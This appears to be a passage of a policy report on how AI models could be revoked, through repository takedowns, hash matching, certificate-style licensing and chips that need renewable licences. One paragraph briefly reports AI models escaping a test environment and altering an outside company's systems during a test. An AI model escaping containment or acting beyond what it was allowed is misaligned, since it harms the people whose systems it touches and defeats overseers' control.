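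GitHub mainly stores code, and its file size limits make it a poor place for large weights, so a removal there is more likely to affect the programs that fetch or run a model than the weights themselves. If a copyright notice concerns only part of a project, GitHub usually gives the owner about one business day to fix the problem before it disables the whole project. It also publishes the notices it receives. When a government asks it to remove something that is unlawful only locally, GitHub tries to block the material only in that country, so a government that wants worldwide removal would need more than an ordinary request.

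ModelScope is subject to Chinese law, which has a notice procedure much like the American one. Under China's Civil Code, a host that receives a notice must forward it to the user and take timely measures, or share liability for any further harm. The user can reply by declaring that nothing unlawful happened. The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to delete prohibited information when they find it and report it to the authorities. The Chinese government could therefore have a model removed from ModelScope quickly. The US government or the EU would have to persuade Alibaba, perhaps by threatening its cloud business abroad, and Alibaba would also have to consider how the Chinese government might react.

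Popular models are often available on both Hugging Face and ModelScope. Hugging Face has been blocked in mainland China since 2023, so Chinese developers have good reason to publish on a domestic site as well. An American order requiring Hugging Face to remove a model would leave the ModelScope page online, and Americans could still download the model there.

In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), Dries Buytaert, founder of the website software project Drupal, argues that repositories should answer for what they control, such as checking where a file came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. That duty is much smaller than deciding which models are too dangerous, and a repository could accept it without testing every upload. It would also make later removals easier, because the repository would already have a record of which models were derived from which.

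### What a file hash can identify

Once a host has removed a file, it needs a way to recognise the file if someone uploads it again. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Identical files always produce the same hash, and in practice different files never do. Hugging Face already displays a hash for each large file, so it could compare new uploads with a list of banned hashes with very little extra work.

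Hash matching works only for exact copies. If someone changes a single digit in one of a model's seven billion weights, the model behaves just as before but the file has a completely different hash. People also change model files for ordinary reasons, such as retraining a model for a particular task, merging it with another, converting it to a new format, or "quantising" it (storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer). A banned model would soon circulate in many versions that a list of hashes could not detect, even if nobody was trying to hide it.

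Sites that look for abusive images have the same problem and partly solve it with perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The FTC's chairman has asked platforms to consider using hashes to stop removed intimate images from reappearing, and to share those hashes with two organisations that help victims, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. In October 2025 Ofcom (2025) credited its enforcement with significant improvements in how services tackle images of child sexual abuse.

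The nearest equivalent for models is to compare the weights themselves. A quantised copy's weights are almost the same as the original's, so a program could probably match them. Light retraining also leaves most weights close to their original values. Other methods infer a model's origin from its behaviour or hide a watermark in its weights before release. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat both with some effort, although both make anonymous misuse harder.

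The distinction in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* between identical and equivalent posts would matter for model takedowns. A court could order a host to remove identical files, because checking hashes requires no judgement. The order could perhaps also cover quantised copies, if a program can identify them reliably. Retrained versions are harder, because retraining may have removed the dangerous ability or made it worse. The host would have to test the model to find out, and the Court of Justice said an order must not require that kind of independent assessment. A regulator could avoid the need for testing by banning every descendant of the model, but that would also ban the harmless ones.

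### Whether to ban a model at repositories and clouds

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wants the US government to ban models that fail a safety assessment, including open-weight ones, but opposes banning open models in general. MacCarthy proposes enforcing the ban through repositories such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Copies would survive, but ordinary companies would find the model as unattractive as other products sold on the dark web.

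Takedowns could plausibly deter ordinary companies from using a model. A bank would not want to explain to its auditors why it was running a prohibited model, and it would get no updates or support. Research on piracy also suggests that removals can change what ordinary people do even when copies remain available. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh, Smith and colleagues, 2020) studied court-ordered blocks in Britain. When internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, users moved to other piracy sites. When they blocked 53 sites in 2014, affected users visited legal subscription services 7–12% more. A ban limited to Hugging Face would probably resemble the 2012 block, with users moving to ModelScope.

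The main objection, which MacCarthy quotes from the AI reporter Tony Peng, is that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad "would simply download" the weights. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images even though criminals break those laws, and that bad actors would need a repository to get a banned model or a cloud company to run it.

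A model can spread without a repository, as LLaMA did by torrent, and people who already have a copy need neither a repository nor a torrent. Small models can also run without the cloud. At four bits per weight, a model with seven billion weights takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and can run on a laptop. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs a group of expensive processors, which most people would have to rent. A ban on running revoked models in the cloud would therefore be more effective against the largest models, which are also usually the most capable.

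Cloud companies could easily enforce only part of a ban on a revoked model. Amazon can stop offering the model in its own catalogue. A customer who rents a bare server and uploads the weights is much harder to detect, because Amazon does not normally inspect what its customers run. It could scan their storage for hashes of the banned weights, but an altered or encrypted file would not match, and other customers would object to the search.

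Governments do not agree on which AI models are dangerous, which also weakens the comparison with child abuse images. Almost every country prohibits those images, possession is usually a crime in itself, and police forces cooperate across borders. MacCarthy accepts that offshore facilities are the real enforcement problem, and proposes cooperating with China and making safety rules a condition of access to the American market. That condition could influence a developer that sells in the United States, but it would matter much less to one that gives its weights away.

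The usefulness of a ban depends largely on the danger it is meant to prevent. Several of MacCarthy's examples are accidents. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, escaped its test environment, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a test. A ban that ordinary businesses obey would remove most of the risk of a model doing something similar while working for one of them, but a single surviving copy would be enough for a group trying to make a biological weapon.

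Buytaert proposes two conditions for blocking a model's release, and the second is also a good test for a later ban. The block should meaningfully reduce the danger and not "merely shift access to another country or distribution channel". A ban on a model that causes accidents could meet that condition even if ModelScope kept the files, but a ban aimed at determined attackers would probably fail it unless the government acted before many people had downloaded the weights.

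## Licensing regimes: how aircraft and website certificates are revoked across borders

A takedown order binds one host at a time. Aviation and the web use certificates that one body issues and many others check, so a single decision can keep an aircraft out of dozens of countries or stop a website loading in most browsers. Revocation fails when those responsible for checking certificates don't check them, or when a government tells its own airlines to keep flying despite the revocation.

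### What a certificate of airworthiness does

An airliner needs two kinds of approval. A type certificate covers the design, and for a Boeing it comes first from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A certificate of airworthiness covers an individual aircraft and comes from the country where it is registered. When a German airline flies to Chicago, the United States relies on the German certificate.

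Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires each member country to recognise another member's certificates if the requirements behind them meet minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets those standards in an annex to the treaty. Without Article 33, an airline might need a separate approval for each aircraft from every country it served.

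The duty also limits what a worried country can do. On 25 May 1979 a DC-10 crashed on take-off from Chicago, killing everyone on board. The FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate on 6 June and banned foreign DC-10s from US airspace. European regulators agreed on an inspection programme and began clearing their own aircraft on 19 June, but the FAA kept its ban until 13 July.

Several European airlines sued. In *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (Robb, 1981), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the ban had broken Article 33. A country could reject a foreign certificate only if the issuing country had fallen below the minimum standards, and the FAA had never alleged that. The FAA also relied on Article 9, which lets a country close its airspace in an emergency, but the court thought that article allowed a country to keep all aircraft out of an area, not to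 ban one model.

The ban had ended long before the ruling, but Robb decided the case anyway because such orders end before a court can review them and the FAA might issue another. Legion LegalTech, which sued in the same city over the 18-day shutdown of Fable 5, could cite that reasoning.

### How countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft of the same model crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. Investigators later traced both accidents to the same flight-control software, but the first regulators acted before anyone had established this.

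China was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX 8. Its regulator gave Chinese airlines until 6 pm on 11 March 2019 to stop commercial flights, according to Reuters' *China suspends commercial operations of Boeing 737-8 planes* (2019). DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019) quotes the regulator's explanation that two newly delivered aircraft had crashed during take-off and that the accidents had "some degree of similarity". The same day, the FAA announced that it still considered the model airworthy.

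| Authority | Start of the ban (GMT) | Flights it stopped | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March, 10:00 | Commercial flights by Chinese airlines | Authority over its own airlines |
| United Kingdom | 12 March, 13:00 | UK-registered aircraft anywhere, and non-European ones in UK airspace | Air Navigation Order 2016 |
| Ireland | 12 March, 15:00 | All flights into and out of Irish airspace | Irish Aviation Authority Act 1993 |
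| European Union | 12 March, 19:00 | Flights in Europe, including foreign airlines' commercial flights to and from the EU | 2018 EU aviation safety regulation |
| United States | 13 March | US airlines anywhere, and everyone in US territory | Emergency powers in federal aviation law |

The two parts of the British ban, in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Boeing 737-8 “MAX” and Boeing 737-9 “MAX” Limitation of Operations* (2019), rest on different kinds of authority. Britain controls aircraft on its own register anywhere, but other countries' aircraft only while they are in its airspace. The Irish Aviation Authority's *IAA Statement* (2019) announced a ban covering Irish airspace. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, used one directive for flights in Europe and another, *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), for airlines from outside the EU.

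The FAA changed its mind on 13 March, after wreckage and better satellite data pointed to similarities between the crashes. By 18 March, all 387 aircraft in the fleet, flown by 59 airlines, were grounded.

FlightGlobal's *Why the Max grounding challenged principle of mutual recognition* points out that the bans on foreign aircraft appeared to contradict Article 33. Under the reasoning in the DC-10 case, Britain could not refuse an American 737 MAX just because it doubted Boeing's design. The UK Civil Aviation Authority came close to invoking the exception when it said it needed assurance that the aircraft were "fully compliant with internationally recognised standards", but it did not accuse the United States of falling below them. The conflict ended after a day, when the FAA grounded the model itself, and no airline is known to have brought a case like the one over the DC-10.

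European governments defended Article 33 against the United States in 1979, but in 2019 they banned an aircraft that the FAA still considered safe. Countries seem willing to stop recognising a foreign certificate when they think passengers may die, whatever the treaty requires.

### How the aircraft returned

The FAA approved a changed design on 17 November 2020 and lifted its order the next day. Airlines still had to modify their aircraft and retrain their pilots. The FAA also warned, in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), that it would restrict foreign aircraft if their home regulators did not require the new design or something equally safe. It cited Article 33 and the minimum standards, which it had failed to invoke in 1979.

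American approval did not return the aircraft to service everywhere. EASA ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions before clearing the model in January 2021. Its director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agency would judge American aircraft more independently in future, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). EASA's *SD 2021-01* (2021) let airlines from outside the EU comply by following the FAA's technical requirements, EASA's own, or an equivalent set from the country of registration. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on the model until January 2023.

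### Why airlines obeyed

A regulator can see an airliner on radar, and the pilot needs permission to land. When Britain announced its ban on the 737 MAX, two Turkish Airlines flights heading there turned back. In June 2019 the airline Norwegian tried to move an empty 737 MAX from Málaga to Stockholm, but Germany refused it entry to German airspace and it diverted to France.

Under the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), an individual or small business risked a civil penalty of up to $13,333 per flight. A large airline could absorb that fine, but an airline that broke the order could also lose the operating certificate it needed to fly, which would ground all its aircraft. In the condition *pS* + *V* > *C*, *V* was the airline's whole business and *C* was the cost of grounding one model.

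Insurance adds a private penalty for defying a grounding. The *London Aircraft Insurance Policy* (1998), a standard wording, makes compliance with official airworthiness orders a condition of any payment. An airline with such a clause that flew despite a grounding would have to pay for a crash itself. Airlines negotiate their own terms, so the standard wording doesn't show what any 737 MAX operator had agreed to.

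### Aircraft that kept flying in Russia

In 2022 Russian airlines were leasing several hundred aircraft from foreign owners, many of them registered in Ireland and Bermuda. The Government of Bermuda's *Impact of the Sanction Regime against Russia* (2022) puts the number of Russian-operated aircraft on Bermuda's register at more than 700. Sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine made it hard for Bermuda's officials to oversee maintenance, so they suspended the certificates of the affected aircraft late on 12 March.

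Two days later Russia passed a law allowing its airlines to put foreign-owned aircraft on the Russian register. The airlines re-registered more than 350, according to Ormsbee (2023) in *Unlawful Seizure*. The Chicago Convention does not allow an aircraft to be validly registered in two countries at once, and Ormsbee finds virtually no legal defence for what Russia did. But the convention covers international flights, and at first Russia used the aircraft only within the country, where Russian officials controlled the airports.

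The revocations had more effect abroad. Turkey and China closed their airspace to aircraft with double registrations. In June 2022 a Sri Lankan court briefly prevented an Aeroflot Airbus from leaving Colombo after the plane's Irish owner sued. Bermuda's decision could therefore restrict where the aircraft flew but not ground them.

### Why revoking a website's certificate often did nothing

When a browser opens a secure website, the site sends a certificate, a signed file showing that a cryptographic key belongs to the site's address. A company or non-profit called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the address. Each browser has a list of the authorities it trusts.

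A thief who steals a bank's secret key can impersonate the bank's website. Industry rules give the authority that issued the bank's certificate 24 hours to revoke it, and allow up to five days for less urgent problems. Traditionally, the authority adds the certificate's serial number to a published list, or replies "revoked" when a browser requests the certificate's status. Neither step changes the certificate file, so the thief can still use it with browsers that don't check for revocation, because its signature is genuine and its date is valid.

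In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) measured how often this protection worked. They used 74 scans of the public internet from October 2013 to March 2015, which contained about five million valid website certificates. More than 8% of the unexpired certificates had been revoked, many of them after Heartbleed, a 2014 software flaw that exposed secret keys. They then set up test websites with revoked certificates and visited them using 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Many desktop browsers checked for revocation only in some circumstances, and no mobile browser checked at all. Chrome relied on a list from Google that covered only 0.35% of all revocations.

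Browser makers did this partly because each check slowed the page down and revealed to the certificate authority which site someone was visiting. If the authority's server was down, a browser that required an answer would have blocked every site that used that authority, so most browsers loaded the page when they got no answer. An attacker who controlled the connection could therefore defeat the check by blocking the request. Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, compared such checks in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps in a crash.

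Those results no longer describe every browser. In April 2025 Mozilla began sending desktop Firefox users a compressed record of essentially all revocations, which requires downloading about 300 kilobytes a day. Firefox checks this record on the user's computer, so an attacker cannot block an individual query and the check does not reveal which sites the user visits. Chrome still uses a selective list of revocations. Much other software, such as scripts and the programs on office devices, never checks whether a certificate has been revoked.

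### How browsers stopped trusting Entrust

A browser maker can also reject an entire certificate authority. Entrust, an American security company, had been selling website certificates since the 1990s. In March 2024, more than 26,000 of its certificates were found to lack a piece of information that industry rules required. Entrust at first declined to revoke them on time, arguing that the error was harmless and that revocation would disrupt its customers.

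On 27 June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates, citing years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. The cut-off eventually took effect in mid-November. Apple chose almost the same date, and Mozilla followed at the end of the month. Certificates that Entrust had issued earlier kept working until they expired, which gave its customers time to find another supplier. In January 2025 Entrust announced the sale of its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

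Three companies did this without a government order or court approval. They changed the software they distributed, and their users around the world received the change in an ordinary update. The decision was so effective because a website certificate is useful only if others recognize it, and an online shop will not buy one that makes Chrome display a warning.

This gives a few private companies a lot of power, and one of them, Google, also issues certificates. Their power has some limits. Browser makers publish their rules, and certificate authorities have to explain their failures in public forums where outsiders can question them. A business can also set its own computers to trust an authority that Chrome rejects.

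A government can go further and create its own certificate authority, as Russia did in March 2022, when sanctions were making it hard for some Russian websites to renew foreign certificates. Chrome, Safari and Firefox never accepted the Russian authority, so to reach those sites without warnings, Russians had to use a domestic browser such as Yandex's or change their settings. As with the leased aircraft, the substitute worked mainly inside Russia.

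### Why expiry works better than revocation

Every website certificate has an expiry date, and almost all software that checks certificates checks the date. A certificate is therefore a permission that lapses unless the issuer renews it. If a certificate lasts *L* days and the issuer revokes it on day *t*, software that checks the date but not revocations will accept it for at most *L* − *t* more days.

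The browser makers and certificate authorities voted in April 2025 to shorten the maximum lifetime in stages.

| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime | Longest use after revocation on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 388 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 190 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 90 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 37 days |

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, offers some that last about six days. Industry rules do not require issuers to publish revocations for such short-lived certificates, because they usually expire before revocation would make much difference.

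An authority that revokes a certificate has to get a message to everyone who might rely on it, and an attacker can block that message. A certificate expires without any action by the authority, so an attacker who cuts the connection between the authority and the certificate's holder only prevents a renewal.

Expiry can also be harder to block in court than revocation. In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert found that it had issued about 83,000 certificates after a faulty check, and gave customers a day to replace them. One customer, the health-payments company Alegeus, persuaded a federal court in Utah to temporarily block DigiCert from revoking its certificates. If the certificates had been about to expire, Alegeus would have needed an order forcing DigiCert to issue new ones, and US courts are generally more reluctant to order a company to act than to order it not to.

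The disadvantage is that honest holders always depend on the issuer. A website goes offline if its owner forgets to renew, and many websites go offline if the authority has a long outage. Automatic renewal prevents most of the lapses caused by forgetting, but it does not help an owner whose issuer refuses to renew for a bad reason.

### Who would check an AI model

A small number of companies distribute hosted models, and they could enforce revocations as browser makers do. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could agree to offer only models whose developers held a current safety certificate, and Apple and Google could require one for apps. A developer that lost its certificate would lose a large share of its business customers but, unlike Entrust, could still sell from its own servers.

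The cloud companies would also have a conflict of interest, because they sell their own models or own stakes in companies that do. A rival that lost its certificate would have reason to suspect their motives, and competition authorities might agree. Browser makers face the same suspicion, but they can usually point to a specific rule that a certificate authority broke, whereas AI has few safety rules that precise.

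No comparable company controls whether someone can run a private copy of a model. The programs that load weights could check a list of revoked models, but many of these programs are open source, so a user could delete the check. Most people who visit a bank's website want their browser to detect an impostor, whereas a user who wants to keep running a revoked model wants the check to fail and controls the computer that performs it.

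A private copy of a model's weights is also harder to stop than a leased aircraft in Russia. The aircraft needs spare parts and can be seized if it lands in a country that enforces the lessor's claim, whereas a file of weights can cross any border unnoticed. An expiry date would not reliably stop the copy either, because nothing in ordinary weights prevents a computer from running them after that date. Developers of chips that need a renewable licence are trying to build the check into the hardware, where the user cannot remove it.

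### State licences for frontier models

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body that September. Congress did not create one, and the review in the June 2026 executive order is voluntary. Commerce's export licence requirement for Fable 5 briefly worked like a licence for a model already on sale, though Congress had not designed the law for that purpose.

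China has something closer to a state licence. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The rules apply to services inside China and have not stopped Chinese developers from publishing model weights that people abroad can download.

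*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) discusses licences for deploying or even developing the most capable models, and compares them with the licences required in aviation, banking and medicine. It also warns that licensing can protect large companies from competition and that the industry may come to dominate its regulator. The main advantage of licensing for revocation is that the state no longer has to find a legal basis in an emergency. The developer already knows who can revoke the licence and on what grounds.

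The effect would depend on what the licence covered. Suspending a licence could stop a hosted model if its developer was within the state's reach. A licence to publish weights would be useful only if the regulator could refuse it before release, because suspending it afterwards would not recall the copies. Aviation officials don't face this problem because they have another chance to stop an aircraft each time it flies.

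Licences for hosted models could also expire every 90 days unless the developer renewed them by submitting incident reports and new test results. A regulator with serious doubts could decline to renew, much as a certificate authority does, and the developer would have to justify continuing. But the regulator would need deadlines and a duty to give reasons. Without them, an official could take a competitor or a political opponent offline by leaving an application unanswered.

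### Whether countries would recognise each other's decisions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system based partly on aviation. An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators enforced them, leaving those regulators to deal with individual companies. Members would ban imports of goods that used AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

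This could give a country reason to enforce a revocation against its own developer, since all its exporters might lose access to foreign markets if it refused. That loss is a much larger *V* than one AI company could face alone. The threat would be weaker against a country as large as China or the United States, because members would badly hurt themselves by carrying it out. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which model had helped design a machine or write its software.

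Aviation also had the advantage that countries could agree on what they were certifying. Engineers in Beijing and Seattle can run the same test to see whether an aircraft's structure can carry a given load. AI researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous, and governments disagree about which dangers matter. The EU's AI Act allows foreign bodies to carry out some official assessments if their country has an agreement with the Union, but that provision covers high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models.

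A recognition treaty might even make revocation harder. If the EU had agreed to accept American safety licences on the terms of Article 33, it could not lawfully exclude a licensed American model unless it accused the US regulator of falling below the agreed standard. The treaty would need to let a country briefly suspend recognition while it examined new evidence. Aviation regulators gave themselves that time in March 2019, and the FAA, which had the closest relationship with Boeing, was among the last major authorities to act.

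## AI chips that need a renewable licence to run

The US government can refuse to let a foreign developer buy more AI chips, but the chips the developer already has keep working. Several researchers have proposed chips that run only while their owner holds a current licence. The authority that issues the licences could then stop a data centre abroad by not renewing them. The proposal is usually called offline licensing, because a chip can check its licence without an internet connection. In the condition *pS* + *V* > *C*, *V* is the value of what a government can withhold, and offline licensing would add to it the computing power a company has already bought. No major chip maker appears to sell an AI chip with a licence lock that governments can use.

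### From issuing a licence to refusing one

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple version that a chip maker could add by updating a chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. The process has five steps:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number. If the regulator approves, it uses a secret key to sign a small file that names the chip, sets an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor) and carries a serial number.
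2. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the licence names this chip and that the serial number is higher than any it has already used.
3. The chip adds the allowance to a counter and subtracts from it as the clock ticks.
4. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks in its memory for another unused licence.
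5. If the regulator has refused to issue one, the chip reports an error and does no further work.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At an assumed 1.5 billion cycles per second, it would last about 7.7 days, and a 30-day licence would need about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles. The allowance counts cycles the chip runs, not calendar days, so a chip running at fewer cycles per second would take more than 30 days to use up the larger allowance. A regulator that wanted every licence to end on a fixed date would need the chip to contain a clock that the owner could not alter.

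Owners could also save licences for later. A company with three unused 30-day licences per chip, besides the one in use, could keep its chips running for up to 120 days after a refusal. Petrie suggests that the regulator require attestation before issuing more licences to a chip. Attestation here is a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its earlier licences.

A chip could also slow down when its licence ends. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a drop to 1% of normal performance. That would make a large training run impractical, but 10,000 slowed chips would still have roughly the computing power of 100 normal ones, which could be enough to run many existing models for a few users. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) favours adjustable slowing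 because a complete shutdown disrupts all other work on the same system. A regulator revoking a model would have to choose between disrupting other work and allowing some use of the model to continue.

### What current chips already have

A chip licence has to resist tampering by the chip's owner, who can open the chip. The owner might load older firmware that has no lock, use one licence on thousands of chips, or interfere with the counter. Anyone who stole the regulator's secret key could issue unlimited licences.

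Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, has some of the necessary protections. Petrie assessed it from Nvidia's public documents, and Ansari examined its counters and its signed reports.

| What the lock needs | Purpose | What the H100 has |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware checks and a block on old versions | Stops the owner from removing the lock | Both |
| Memory that the owner cannot rewrite | Records which licences the chip has used | Some, but possibly too little spare space |
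| Attestation | Proves that the lock is in place | Signed reports, which may need new fields |
| A reliable meter | Measures use | Counters designed for debugging |
| Protection against physical attack | Stops the owner from altering the circuits | Too little against a well-funded attacker |

Petrie estimated in April 2024 that a chip maker could build a first version in about three months and deploy one within a year. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years. The estimates differ largely because they assume different attackers. A firmware lock might stop a company that bought a few smuggled chips, but a government laboratory could spend months taking a chip apart.

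Chip owners may find ways around a licence check, as they did with an earlier Nvidia restriction. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. It then accidentally released software that removed the limit from one type of card, and by 2022 miners had a program that fully unlocked the cards. A government trying to keep its AI data centres running would have far more money and a stronger motive than those miners.

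The licence itself has a commercial precedent. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers pay to unlock later, and Ansari reports that RAND compared its proposal with that product. But a customer who defeats Intel's lock risks a lawsuit and the loss of support, and those risks may do little to deter a foreign government from defeating an export lock.

### Locks in the hardware

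Firmware gives an attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block would control an essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would turn it off without a valid licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

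Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. A block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. The regulator's public key is permanently wired into the circuit, and the chip contains no secret that an attacker could extract to forge licences.

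Permanent wiring also means that a software update cannot fix the chips if someone finds a weakness in the signature method. Petrie suggests using several methods in different blocks, including some that quantum computers could not break. The design would also need a new generation of chips, and Ansari cites an estimate that these would take four more years after development to become widespread enough.

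*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system called flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which would inspect everything going in and out. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

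The guarantee processor could enforce detailed rules, such as allowing a company to do ordinary computing but requiring a licence for a very large training run. It could also stop the chip if the owner failed to install updated rules every three months or so. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be.

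### Checking where a chip is

Location verification tests whether a chip is near a trusted computer, called a landmark. The landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ (300 km per ms × round-trip time) ÷ 2

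If a landmark in Singapore gets an answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow answer is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because a busy network can delay the answer from a nearby chip. An owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but to make it seem nearer, the owner would have to extract its secret key and put the key in a device close to the landmark.

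Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Location checks are therefore much closer to practical use than a secure off-switch. With location checks alone, though, the regulator learns only that a chip may be in the wrong country.

Petrie and colleagues describe how a flexHEG chip could restrict itself whenever it failed to confirm that it was in a permitted area. Whoever ran the landmarks could then disable a particular chip by not answering its requests. Anonymous requests would make it harder to single out one chip, but the operator could refuse to answer them.

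### What a refusal to renew would stop

Suppose that licences last 30 days and that licensed chips supply 70% of the computing power running a revoked model. The authority stops renewing the licences, and no owner has stockpiled any. If the expiry dates are spread evenly, 35% of the total computing power goes offline by day 15 and the full 70% by day 30. The other 30% comes from chips that don't need a licence, so it continues as before, and some users may move the model to those chips.

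Shorter licences would make a revocation take effect sooner but would leave honest owners more vulnerable to network failures. Petrie suggests that licences last long enough, perhaps several days, for engineers to restore a broken connection, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

The location of the 70% matters too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance, and China about 15%. Locking the chips in every American data centre would give high coverage, but the US government can already order the companies that run those centres to stop. Locks would add most in countries where US orders have no force, and that is also where chip owners have the most reason to avoid them.

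A chip licence also covers all of a customer's computing. If a cloud company in Hangzhou uses 5% of its licensed chips for a revoked model and the rest for hospitals and online shops, refusing to renew the licence stops all of it. The licensing state could instead offer to renew if the company removed the model. That might well work, but the company would still be choosing whether to obey a threat, and the state would need a way to verify the removal.

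To stop only the revoked model, the chip would have to recognise it. A list of banned file hashes would miss altered copies, as it does at repositories. A guarantee processor could instead run only approved models and refuse everything else. Every company that retrained a model would then need approval for its new version, which would give the approving authority enormous power over ordinary software. (Developers can also encrypt a model so that it needs its own key.)

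Petrie and colleagues suggest making a chip lock less restrictive by always allowing certain safe work, including running approved models. The lock could not then be used to revoke those models, because the authority could never withdraw its approval. They acknowledge that such approvals are risky, since a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release.

Chip licences would do little to control small models. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics cards, partly because criminals with small amounts of computing power would be unlikely to get the weights of powerful models. That may be true of hosted models on protected chips, but not of an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on a laptop.

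### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location checks on advanced AI chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require companies to verify where the chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. The bill as drafted allows for inspections of data centres, declarations by companies, or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), but none of these methods would switch a chip off.

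Negotiators included the Act in the annual defence bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the agreed text on 8 December 2026. The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. Lawmakers had become more willing to act after questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling of the company's chips.

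The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Foster has an interest in saying so and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. But Nvidia has developed its own location software, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to accept.

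Nvidia described that software in December 2025 as a monitoring tool that data-centre operators could choose to install. It can report on chips, including their location, but cannot change how they work. A smuggler would not install it, so it would be little use against smuggling without a legal requirement.

Nvidia rejects remote disabling. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because a switch built into the hardware would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and that had a built-in way for officials to decrypt messages. Researchers found a flaw in it, and few people wanted to buy it.

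Supporters of chip controls fairly reply that a lock does not have to give anyone access to the owner's data. CNAS (2024) cites the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and computers, which blocks unauthorised software while protecting the customer's privacy. The comparison is less reassuring about control, because Apple's customers mostly want that protection, whereas an export lock exists to stop owners from using their own chips.

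### China's questions about the H20

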